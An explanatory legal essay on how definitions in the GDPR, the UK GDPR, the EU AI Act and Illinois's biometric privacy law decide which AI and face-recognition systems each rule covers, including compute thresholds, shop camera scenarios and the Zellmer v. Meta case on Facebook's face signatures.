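# How legal definitions decide which AI systems a rule covers

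## What a legal definition does, and the laws compared here

A legal definition fixes what a term means in one law, and so determines who has to obey that law. Most regulatory duties state who or what they cover, such as providers of general-purpose AI models, and what those covered must do, such as keep technical documentation or report serious incidents. Public argument about AI regulation mostly concerns what the duties require, but any legal analysis first has to establish who or what they cover, and the definitions settle that. A company whose product falls outside the defined term has no duties under that rule, however demanding the rule is. In the EU, the UK and several US states, four terms now determine much of what AI rules cover: biometric data, emotion recognition, general-purpose AI model and frontier model.

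### Gap, overreach and redesign

Suppose a town worries about people spying over garden walls, and requires a licence for any drone that weighs more than 250 grams and carries a camera. A gap is conduct that carries the risk behind the rule but falls outside its definition, such as hovering a 240-gram camera drone outside a bedroom window. Overreach is conduct that the definition catches although it does not carry the risk, such as a farmer flying a five-kilogram camera drone over her own empty wheat field. Redesign is changing a product, a model or a company's structure so that it falls outside the definition. For example, a manufacturer whose drone weighs 260 grams can fit a smaller battery, reduce the weight to 245 grams and sell the drone licence-free with the same camera.

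It is hard to prove that a manufacturer redesigned a product because of a rule. A 245-gram drone on sale does not show that the licence rule led to it, since the manufacturer may have wanted a lighter drone anyway. Stronger evidence would be, for example, a statement from the company, or a change made just as the rule took effect that served no other obvious purpose.

Lawyers usually call a definition under-inclusive if it misses cases the rule should cover, and over-inclusive if it covers cases the rule should not. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) says a legal definition must avoid both faults. It must also be precise and understandable, and should be practicable and flexible. Some of these requirements are backed by law. EU legislation has to respect proportionality and legal certainty, and US courts can strike down a law for vagueness. Schuett finds that existing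 definitions of "artificial intelligence" do not meet the most important requirements, and concludes that AI regulations should not use the term to define their scope.

Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would cover a pocket calculator, and another third had no definition. Weitzel argues that even the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which depends on whether software "infers" how to generate its outputs, covers Minecraft and Microsoft Word. A court could well read "infers" more narrowly. The breadth of this definition also matters less than it seems to, because the Act attaches most of its duties to narrower categories within it. Weitzel concedes that a loose idea of "system" will rarely matter until a high-risk system is involved.

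### The kinds of test

The laws compared here use seven kinds of test, and a single definition often combines two or three of them. Most of the EU examples below come from the AI Act's list of definitions, and *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the amended text.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Closed list | In Illinois, "biometric identifier" means a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. |
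| Purpose of use | An EU "emotion recognition system" is one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions. |
| Ability to identify a person | Under the GDPR, the product of face processing is biometric data only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. |
| Kind of input | An EU emotion recognition system must work from biometric data, so inferring anger from a voice can count and inferring it from the wording of an email does not. |
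| Training compute | EU law presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. |
| Company revenue | California keeps its heaviest frontier-model duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. |
| Market status | The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models still in research or prototyping, before their release on the market. |

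Each test depends on something different that a developer can change. A closed list depends on the trait the product measures, and a compute test depends on the size of the training run. For the purpose test, the AI Act takes a system's intended purpose from what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore produces much of the evidence that decides how the law will classify its product. Under the Act's wording, a new brochure could in principle move a system out of a category without any change to the software, whether or not any company has done this.

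EU lawmakers have shown that they see the problem. In 2026 they banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent. As European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains, the ban reaches systems intended for this, and also systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards in place. A disclaimer about the product's purpose won't help in the second case. (The same amendment tied another term, "safety component", more closely to the provider's stated purpose, so purpose tests are hardly in retreat.)

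### Bright lines and open standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economic analysis that later writers start from, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A rule has its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or agency judges what somebody did. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to use, both for the people who must guess how a court will read them and for the court. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

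Kaplow (2012) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a law's level of detail is a separate question from whether it is fixed in advance. A rule can be fixed in advance and still take a lot of work to check. The AI Act's high-risk category, for example, refers to a series of EU product laws, including one on marine equipment. Weitzel observes that a software developer who wanted to map the whole category would end up reading international maritime conventions. A "bright line" usually means a rule that is both fixed in advance and simple.

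The weakness of bright-line rules for AI is that lawmakers must know in advance which feature accompanies the danger. Weitzel gives the example of a law on abusive images that defines AI by the most common technique in 2018, generative adversarial networks. By 2024 most image generators used diffusion instead, so such a law would have missed them. Weitzel expects numerical thresholds to become outdated in the same way. The European Commission partly agrees. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but use it anyway, largely because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

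An open standard, such as "significant generality" in the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, can cover techniques nobody has thought of yet, but a small developer may not know whether it applies to them. Vagueness also doesn't stop developers from redesigning systems to avoid a rule. Weitzel suggests that it deters cautious developers but attracts bolder ones, who like a term they can argue about. A developer knows exactly where to stop when the limit is a number, but can go further under a vague phrase and hope to win the argument.

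Weitzel advises choosing the definition whose errors are easier to tolerate, which means a broad one for autonomous weapons, where a gap could be deadly, and a narrow, specific one for telemarketing, where a gap means some extra phone calls. This seems right, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which telemarketers and weapons developers may both use.

### The laws and their legal force

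The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK GDPR is the version Britain kept after leaving the EU. Both are binding and apply whenever an AI system processes information about identifiable people, although neither is an AI law. They give stricter protection to "special category data", which includes biometric data used to uniquely identify a person.

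The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament keeps up to date, summarises the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Act's last line makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 113*), so national parliaments don't have to pass it again. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and is equally binding.

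The Act sets different duties for AI systems and AI models but never defines "AI model" by itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that view, GPT-3.5 was a model and ChatGPT was a system built on it.

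Companies have tried to use the limits of legal definitions to their advantage. Clearview AI, a US firm whose face recognition system drew on up to three billion images, told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of face data. Clearview kept operating in most of the US but had to stop in the EU, Canada and Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that outcome mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is not evidence that such arguments succeed.

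Official guidelines rank below the binding texts. The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and its 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets that chapter. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission also states that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees with the guidelines may be right and may eventually win in court, but it would first have to deal with the Commission's enforcement. A provider that relies on them has no guarantee either, because the Court could interpret the Act differently and the Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines.

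Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has a similar standing. It explains how the regulator understands the UK GDPR, but the courts ultimately decide what the law means.

The US state laws are statutes, each binding within its own state's reach. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets individuals sue companies that mishandle their biometric identifiers. California and New York have newer laws for developers of the largest AI models. Each statute defines its own terms, so a product can meet a definition in Illinois law but not the closest equivalent in EU law.

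### When the AI Act applies

The Act takes effect in stages. These are the dates that matter most here, following the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the first prohibitions apply.
- 2 August 2025: duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission can enforce those duties.
- 2 December 2026: the ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images applies, along with one on child sexual abuse material.
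- 2 December 2027: duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, those on the Act's own list of sensitive uses in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The AI Act's duties for model providers were binding from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Its powers now include demanding access to a model, ordering a provider to reduce risks, fining the provider up to 3% of global annual turnover and having the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

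The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the Parliament, the first harmonised standard did not appear until October 2026.

Coverage also depends on whether a system was on the market before the start date. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt from the new duties until the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

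### Counting training compute

Several of the definitions depend on how much computation was used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Computers usually handle fractions and very large or very small values as floating-point numbers, and multiplying two of them is one operation. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It differs from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

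For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training, counting repeats. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

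The European Commission works through some unnamed real models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. It has less than a sixth of the larger model's parameters but took more computation to train. A threshold of 10^23, the Commission's first marker for general-purpose models, would cover the smaller model but not the larger one.

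A dense model with 100 billion parameters would need to train on roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the 10^26 operations in the California and New York definitions would take ten times as many tokens.

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, used about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is within 30% of the true figure. The hardware count is often safer for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, because putting their total parameter count into the formula would overstate the compute, sometimes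 by a lot.

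## When a picture of a face becomes biometric data in the EU and the UK

Under the GDPR, whether a photograph of a face becomes biometric data depends on what someone does with it, not on a number like a compute threshold. Whether the strictest rules apply depends on why they do it. A portrait kept in an employee's personnel file is ordinary personal data. Suppose the employer then runs software that, without changing the image, measures the face precisely enough to tell this employee from anyone else. The measurements are biometric data, even if the employer uses them only to order safety goggles that fit. If the employer uses them to unlock the office door when the employee walks up, they are also special category data, which is subject to the strictest rules.

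### The two tests in the GDPR

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" relating to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". The data must also "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The article gives facial images and fingerprints ("dactyloscopic data") as examples.

Article 9(1) prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Anyone relying on an exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6. The goggles measurements meet the definition in Article 4(14), which depends on what the data can do. But the prohibition in Article 9(1) doesn't cover them, because they aren't processed for the purpose of uniquely identifying anyone.

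Recital 51 deals with photographs. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot override them.) Under the recital, as reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data*, handling photographs "should not systematically be considered" special category processing. Photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by "a specific technical means" that allows unique identification or authentication. Without that limit, a newspaper would need an exception for its whole picture archive.

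The Irish government relied on this reasoning for its Public Services Card, which people use to claim welfare and other public services. It argued that collecting a simple JPEG and printing it on the card did not involve special category data (Oireachtas, 2018). This was probably right for the printed photo, but the department behind the card also ran face-matching software on applicants' photos. In June 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the department €550,000 after finding that it had no valid legal basis for collecting biometric data this way.

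The law firm McGarr Solicitors contends that any facial image that allows identification, even a plain photo, is biometric data, so whoever holds it needs a legal basis under Article 9 as well as Article 6. The best argument for this view is that Article 4(14) names facial images as an example. But the examples there illustrate data that results from technical processing, and recital 51 would make little sense if every recognisable portrait qualified. Even if the firm were right about Article 4(14), Article 9 would still apply only if the purpose test in Article 9(1) were met.

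### How the UK regulator applies the tests

The UK GDPR kept the same two tests and the same sentence on photographs, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR* shows. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the tests using the term "biometric recognition", which data protection law does not define. It comes from an international technical standard and means recognising people automatically from their biological or behavioural characteristics. In its *Biometric recognition* guidance, the ICO says that the term closely matches the special category test and that some readers already know it. The ICO's earlier work had also found that unclear terminology was confusing people about the law.

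A biometric recognition system starts with a sample, such as a photo. An algorithm extracts features from the sample, often as a string of numbers, and the system stores them as a biometric template. To recognise the person later, the system extracts features from a new sample and estimates how likely it is that both sets belong to the same person. It reports a match if the similarity reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold produces more false matches, and the ICO warns organisations never to treat a match as a fact.

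As the ICO uses the term, a recognition system exists to identify people, so every such system uses special category data. This is true both of identification, where the system searches a database to find out who someone is, and of verification, where it checks one stored record to see if someone is who they claim to be.

Under the guidance, "allow or confirm" in Article 4(14) refers to the properties of the data, so features good enough to single someone out are biometric data even if nobody plans to use them that way. "Unique identification" also requires more than being identifiable. Drawing on the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in *Bridges*, a case about face recognition by South Wales Police, the ICO takes it to mean singling a person out precisely from the data alone. A blurred photo of a man standing outside his own house may well identify him, but it does not uniquely identify him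 in this sense.

The same reasoning applies to voices. An employer's recording of a meeting is personal data because colleagues may recognise who is speaking, but it isn't biometric data. If the employer then uses software to learn each person's voice and label the transcript with names, every stage from enrolment onwards involves special category data.

According to the regulator, an organisation that collects biometric data to identify people is processing special category data from the moment of collection, even before it makes any comparison. This applies even if the search finds no match or the organisation never learns anyone's name. A company therefore can't enrol its customers' faces this year and wait until it switches on the matching to consider Article 9.

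According to the ICO's *About this guidance*, the guidance does not cover the separate data protection rules for law enforcement and the security services, or systems that classify or categorise people, for example by age or sex. A UK company selling age-estimation software can use the guidance's definitions, but the guidance does not explain how they apply to such software. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are now in force, so parts of it may change.

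### The AI Act's wider definition

Article 3(34) of the AI Act repeats the GDPR definition almost word for word, including the two examples, but leaves out the part about unique identification. Kindt (2025), in *EU biometric data regulation*, treats it as a separate definition, which lawmakers adopted so that the Act could regulate systems for emotion recognition and categorisation. On this reading, measurements of how a patient walks are biometric data under the AI Act even if they could never uniquely identify the patient.

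The first sentence of recital 14, however, says that "biometric data" should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR definition (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 14 Biometric data*). This is the main argument for reading the two laws alike. A practical argument is that the same company will often have to apply both laws to the same camera, which is awkward if one term has two meanings. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force alongside it, and recital 39 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 39*) refers to the ban in Article 9(1) of the GDPR on biometric processing outside law enforcement.

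The arguments for reading the two definitions differently seem stronger. Lawmakers copied a definition but left out one clause, which is hard to explain as an accident. The second sentence of recital 14 adds that biometric data can be used to categorise people and recognise emotions, neither of which requires knowing who someone is. If the AI Act covered only data that can identify someone, a developer could take an emotion recognition system outside the rules by making its measurements slightly less precise. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adopt the wider reading and cite recital 14, which can also be cited for the narrower one. The guidelines are still a draft, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence how regulators classify systems.

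Under the wider reading, the words "in light of" can still have some effect. Both definitions require "specific technical processing", and it makes sense to read that requirement the same way in each, so that a photo that hasn't been processed in this way is not biometric data under either law. This fits the Commission's examples, in which software that infers emotions from someone's typing rhythm uses biometric data, but software that follows a person by a red scarf does not.

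Confusion persists even in official guidance. The European Commission's *Biometrics* help page for companies opens by calling biometric data a special category of personal data, without mentioning the purpose test in Article 9(1). The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators, have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In mid-2026, *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that a first draft would appear soon and that a final version might follow by the end of the year.

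### Identification, verification and categorisation

Meeting the definition in Article 3(34) does not by itself create duties under the AI Act. Those depend on what the system is for.

**Remote biometric identification** is on the AI Act's high-risk list. According to the European Commission, a system counts only if its purpose is to establish people's identity, it works without their active involvement, typically at a distance, and it compares their biometric data with a reference database. To be actively involved, people must knowingly take part, for instance by stepping up to a sensor. Being told about the cameras is not enough. The Act bans real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions. Kindt notes that it does not ban use by shops or other private bodies, which is in principle high-risk.

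Biometric verification is outside the high-risk list if its sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. This excludes a passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport's chip. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, the European Commission treats it as remote identification. The GDPR has no such exception for verification, because checking a face against a single record still means processing biometric data to identify someone.

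**Biometric categorisation** means assigning people to groups by their biometric data. The European Commission's *Recital 16* lists characteristics such as sex, age, hair colour, tattoos, personality traits and religion. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Systems that infer other attributes protected by Article 9(1) of the GDPR, such as health, are high-risk. For the rest, including those that infer age or sex, the only duty is to inform people. The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it bans at work and in schools with some exceptions.

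The definition of categorisation excludes a system if the categorising is "ancillary" to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Under Recital 16, the feature must also be unusable without the main service, and a company must not build it in to avoid the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* collects the Commission's examples. A filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face is ancillary, because it has no use apart from selling the product. A photo filter inside a social network is also ancillary. Software that guesses users' politics from their photos to target political messages is not, because running a social network does not technically require it.

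The GDPR and the AI Act may conflict over the most sensitive categories of data. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the GDPR allows some sensitive processing with explicit consent, while the AI Act bans certain inferences outright. The Forum asks for further guidance on how the two laws fit together.

### One shop camera under three laws

A supermarket might have a camera above its entrance, with software that counts visitors, estimates their ages so staff know whom to ask for ID when selling alcohol, and checks faces against a watch list of people banned for stealing. The outcome in this example is the same under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, while the AI Act applies only in the EU.

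| Function | GDPR and UK GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people | Ordinary personal data at most | No biometric data |
| Counting each person only once, by face | Special category data | Unclear |
| Estimating age | Not special category data | Biometric categorisation, not high-risk, with a duty to inform |
| Matching faces to a watch list | Special category data about everyone scanned | High-risk if it works without people's active involvement |

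Counting visitors is the simplest case, because the software has to detect that a person has come in but doesn't have to measure anyone's face. The European Commission puts thermal cameras that count train passengers outside the high-risk list and says they do not rely on biometric data. If the shop uses ordinary video, the people in it are recognisable and data protection law applies, but a "legitimate interest" can be the legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this basis require that the interest is lawful and clearly stated, that the data is really needed, and that the interests of the people filmed do not outweigh the shop's. The shop cannot use this basis if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A light beam across the door also counts visitors, so a shop that films faces just to count them may fail the second condition.

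The answer changes if the manager wants to know how many *different* people came in. To avoid counting someone twice by face, the software has to make a template for each visitor and compare it with the earlier ones. That singles people out, and the ICO's guidance treats it as special category processing even though the shop never learns a name. The AI Act is harder to apply. The European Commission accepts that identification need not reveal someone's civil identity, and that a reference database can hold data about just one person. But it says police analysis of footage from a single crime scene is not remote identification, because nobody compares the faces with an outside database. The shop could argue that it doesn't use an outside database either, since it compares visitors only with others who came in that day.

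When a shop uses age estimation software, the software measures a customer's face and produces a result such as "about 19". Thousands of people look about 19, so the result cannot identify anyone. The measurements may be detailed enough to identify the customer, in which case they are biometric data. Article 9(1) still does not apply, because the shop is not trying to identify anyone.

Under the AI Act, a supermarket's age estimator categorises people by age. The European Commission puts age estimation outside the high-risk class because Article 9(1) of the GDPR does not protect age. Its examples include keeping children out of certain premises and checking buyers at tobacco vending machines. The ancillary exception probably does not help the shop, since an age estimator can work independently of a supermarket. So the duty to inform described in SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines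 on AI transparency obligations* has applied since 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting or preventing crime, with safeguards. A shop might try to rely on that where selling alcohol to minors is an offence, but it would have to show that the law permits this use.

A shop can meet the duty to inform with little more than a sign, and customers may reasonably want to know about the camera, even if the duty is arguably a mild overreach when the camera deletes its data on each face immediately. For websites, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) recommend the same kind of design. Platforms should avoid age checks that allow unambiguous identification of users, and their duty to protect minors does not by itself justify permanently storing anyone's age.

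If the shop uses the same software to choose adverts by the age and sex of whoever stands in front of a screen, the system identifies nobody, so Article 9 does not cover it, and neither attribute makes it high-risk. This is not a gap if the rules exist only to stop companies recognising people, but it leaves little protection if they are also meant to stop companies judging people by their bodies without their agreement. Adding ethnicity would bring the system under Article 9, because the Court of Justice treats data that reveals a protected characteristic as special category data in its own right.

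The watch list triggers the strictest treatment. To find one banned shoplifter, the software has to make a template of each face that enters the shop, so the shop needs an Article 9 exception for every customer. Explicit consent is hardly realistic, because the people on the list would refuse it. Under the AI Act, a ceiling camera that scans people as they walk in appears to count as remote identification, for which the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027.

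But the European Commission puts a very similar system outside the high-risk class. At a stadium entrance, a camera that checks visitors against a list of banned people is not "remote" if they have to step in front of it to get in. On the draft's wording, a supermarket could also leave the high-risk class by replacing the ceiling camera with a gate where customers face a scanner, though nothing in the Commission's examples indicates that any shop has tried this. The watch list, the templates and the risk of turning away an innocent person by mistake would stay the same. The Act's defenders can answer that a gate makes the scanning obvious, so people can shop elsewhere, and that covert scanning of crowds was the main worry. That is a fair answer for a stadium but a weaker one for the only supermarket in a village. The GDPR would still apply in full in either case.

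A shop could also track a suspect through the aisles by clothing and body outline. The European Commission takes the view that police tracking of this kind does not involve biometric data, provided the software extracts no biometric features. Splitting the camera's software into separate products is less likely to keep it outside the rules. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as treating components that work together and materially influence a decision as one system, to stop providers from avoiding the rules this way.

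Overreach is easier to see in the workplace. In one of the ICO's examples, employees can choose to unlock a work device with their face instead of a password, and the template stays on the device. The template is still special category data, with the same legal status as the watch list. The AI Act does not list this kind of verification as high-risk.

### Deleting the template, or never making one

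A face template is still biometric data if the system finds no match and deletes it within a second. The ICO treats data that could uniquely identify someone as biometric data regardless of how long it exists. EU data protection authorities likewise hold that a shop needs an exception for every passer-by whose face it turns into a template for matching, even if it deletes the template at once. Quick deletion reduces the damage if someone breaks into the system, and it helps the shop show that it keeps no more data than it needs.

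Under the GDPR, an age estimator's internal measurements are not biometric data if they are too coarse to tell two 40-year-olds apart, because Article 4(14) covers only data that can identify a person. A vendor could check this by trying to match people using the measurements. The result would make no difference under the AI Act, because the definition in Article 3(34) does not require that the data can identify anyone. The European Commission says that searching footage for people with certain eye or hair colours may count as categorisation, although it involves no identifying template.

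Where the face template is stored can also matter. The Commission describes verification as a comparison with data on the person's own device or card, or in an encrypted database for which only that person holds the key. A bank's system fits this description less well if the bank can read the database that holds its customers' templates, although the system would still not be "remote" if customers knowingly present their faces.

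On the usual reading of recital 51, photographs kept after their templates are deleted are ordinary personal data again, although anyone with the right software could rebuild the templates in minutes. A large archive of labelled portraits therefore carries much of the risk that the special category rules address, but those rules don't apply until somebody runs the software. The AI Act closes part of this gap by banning AI systems that scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Kindt gives Clearview AI as the example behind that ban. The Dutch, French, Greek and Italian authorities had already fined the company under data protection law.

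## Facebook's face signatures and the Illinois biometric law

For several years Facebook ran face recognition software on photos its users uploaded, including photos of people who had never opened an account. Under the GDPR, whether the strictest rules applied would depend on why Facebook scanned a face. In Illinois, the outcome depended on a short list of body scans in a 2008 law, and on whether a scan on that list must also be able to identify someone to be covered.

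### What the Illinois Act covers

Illinois legislators passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act after Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, announced its bankruptcy. The company had stored thousands of fingerprints, and legislators worried that people could not replace a stolen fingerprint the way they could a social security number. Ferrero recounts in *Identifiable to Whom?* (University of Chicago Law Review, 2025) that the Act then went almost unused. In 2015 a federal judge wrote that he knew of no court that had interpreted it. Since 2018 people have filed several thousand lawsuits under it.

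The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) limits biometric identifiers to fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of face or hand geometry. A person's walk or typing rhythm is therefore not a biometric identifier under the Act, however reliably it identifies them. The Act also explicitly excludes several kinds of data, including photographs, written signatures, demographic data, physical descriptions such as height or eye colour, and certain health care information.

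A second category, "biometric information", covers any information based on a biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual", in whatever form a company stores it. A company therefore can't avoid the Act by converting a fingerprint into a code and deleting the fingerprint. But the category doesn't cover information derived from an excluded item, such as a photograph.

Before a private company collects either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. A company that holds such data must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The Act exempts government bodies, financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, and their affiliates.

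According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Facebook's parent company, Meta, asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a suit over the use of people's facial data to train AI models. Meta argued partly that its financial services subsidiary qualifies it for the Act's affiliate exemption. If the judge agrees, a large technology company could avoid the Act by owning a qualifying subsidiary, without changing how it uses facial data. Nothing indicates that Meta set up the subsidiary for this purpose.

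Individuals can sue, and the potential damages explain why companies fight so hard over the definitions. A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if greater, plus legal fees. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan was a separate violation. A restaurant worker who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could, in theory, claim $500,000 for negligence alone.

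Legislators amended the law in response in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, that now counts as one violation, and the person can recover damages at most once, so the restaurant worker could claim $1,000. The amendment also confirmed that people can consent with an electronic signature. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Illinois, applied the new limit to pending lawsuits (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

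### Scans made from photographs

Because the Act does not count photographs as biometric identifiers, companies could argue that nothing computed from a photograph is one either. Shutterfly, which helped customers tag people in online albums, argued that the Act covered only scans of people who are physically present. Fortune (2017) reported that a judge rejected this argument because the Act protects face geometry. In *Rivera v. Google Inc* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss a suit over face templates that Google had made from photos.

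The judges' reading fits the structure of the Act, which excludes derived data only in its definition of biometric information. A photo is not a biometric identifier, but a template made from one can still be a scan of face geometry, just as a template made from a live camera can. The GDPR similarly treats photographs as ordinary personal data until someone processes them with software that can identify the people in them. The judges' reading does leave a conflict within the definition of biometric information. A code computed from a photo's template is based on a biometric identifier, which that definition covers, but is also derived from a photograph, which it excludes.

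Facebook users brought one of the largest of these suits, over the templates Facebook had made of their faces. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to decide the case without a trial, because the sides disagreed about how the software scanned a face. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the suit continue. It held that making a face template without consent was the harm the Act was meant to prevent.

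### How Tag Suggestions worked

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook. He sued because his friends had uploaded photographs of him. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) describes how Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, which the company launched in 2010, processed such photos in four stages:

1. The software looked for human faces in the photo and cropped an image of each one.
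2. It tried to standardise each crop by centring the face, turning it to the front and scaling it.
3. If that worked, it computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that particular image of the face.
4. It compared the signature with stored face templates and then deleted the signature.

Facebook kept templates only for its users. It compared each signature only with the templates of users who had switched on face recognition and were connected to the person uploading the photo. If one matched, Facebook suggested that the uploader tag that friend. It deleted each signature within a fraction of a second, whether or not it found a match. Nobody disputed that Facebook had made signatures of Zellmer's face, but it never had a template for him.

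### Why non-users are protected, and why Zellmer lost

The lower court had ruled for Meta because Zellmer had no relationship with the company. The judge thought it unreasonable to read the Act as requiring Meta to ask permission from everyone who appears in other people's photos, since the company could not realistically do so.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The consent duty protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, and the word "person" would add nothing if only customers counted. Illinois courts apply clear wording even when the results are harsh or absurd. If Meta had collected a biometric identifier from Zellmer without his consent, it would have violated the Act whether or not he had an account.

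Zellmer still lost, because the judges decided that a face signature was not a biometric identifier. He argued that scans of face geometry qualify simply because they are on the law's list of biometric identifiers. The definition of biometric information includes the words "used to identify an individual", but the definition of biometric identifier does not. The judges answered that an identifier must be on the list, but that a scan of face geometry must also be able to identify someone.

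The Ninth Circuit's main argument was that an identifier, in ordinary English, is something that identifies. It added that everything on the Illinois list is unique to a person, and that neighbouring provisions of the Act also concern data that can identify people. Judges sometimes use the ordinary meaning of a term to limit a broad statutory definition, as the US Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States*. A woman had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The chemicals met the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, but the Court would not treat a local assault as chemical warfare.

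The remaining question was whether face signatures could identify anyone. Meta relied on a written statement from Gary McCoy, a product manager at Facebook, who said that the numbers contained no information about the geometry of a face, that nobody could reverse-engineer them, and that non-users remained anonymous to Facebook.

Zellmer replied that a signature could predict a person's age and sex. He also pointed out that the software flagged some faces as "recognizable" and recorded where in the photo a face appeared. The judges found that none of this contradicted McCoy. Knowing someone's sex only narrows the search to about half the population, and the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. The flag meant only that the image contained a usable face.

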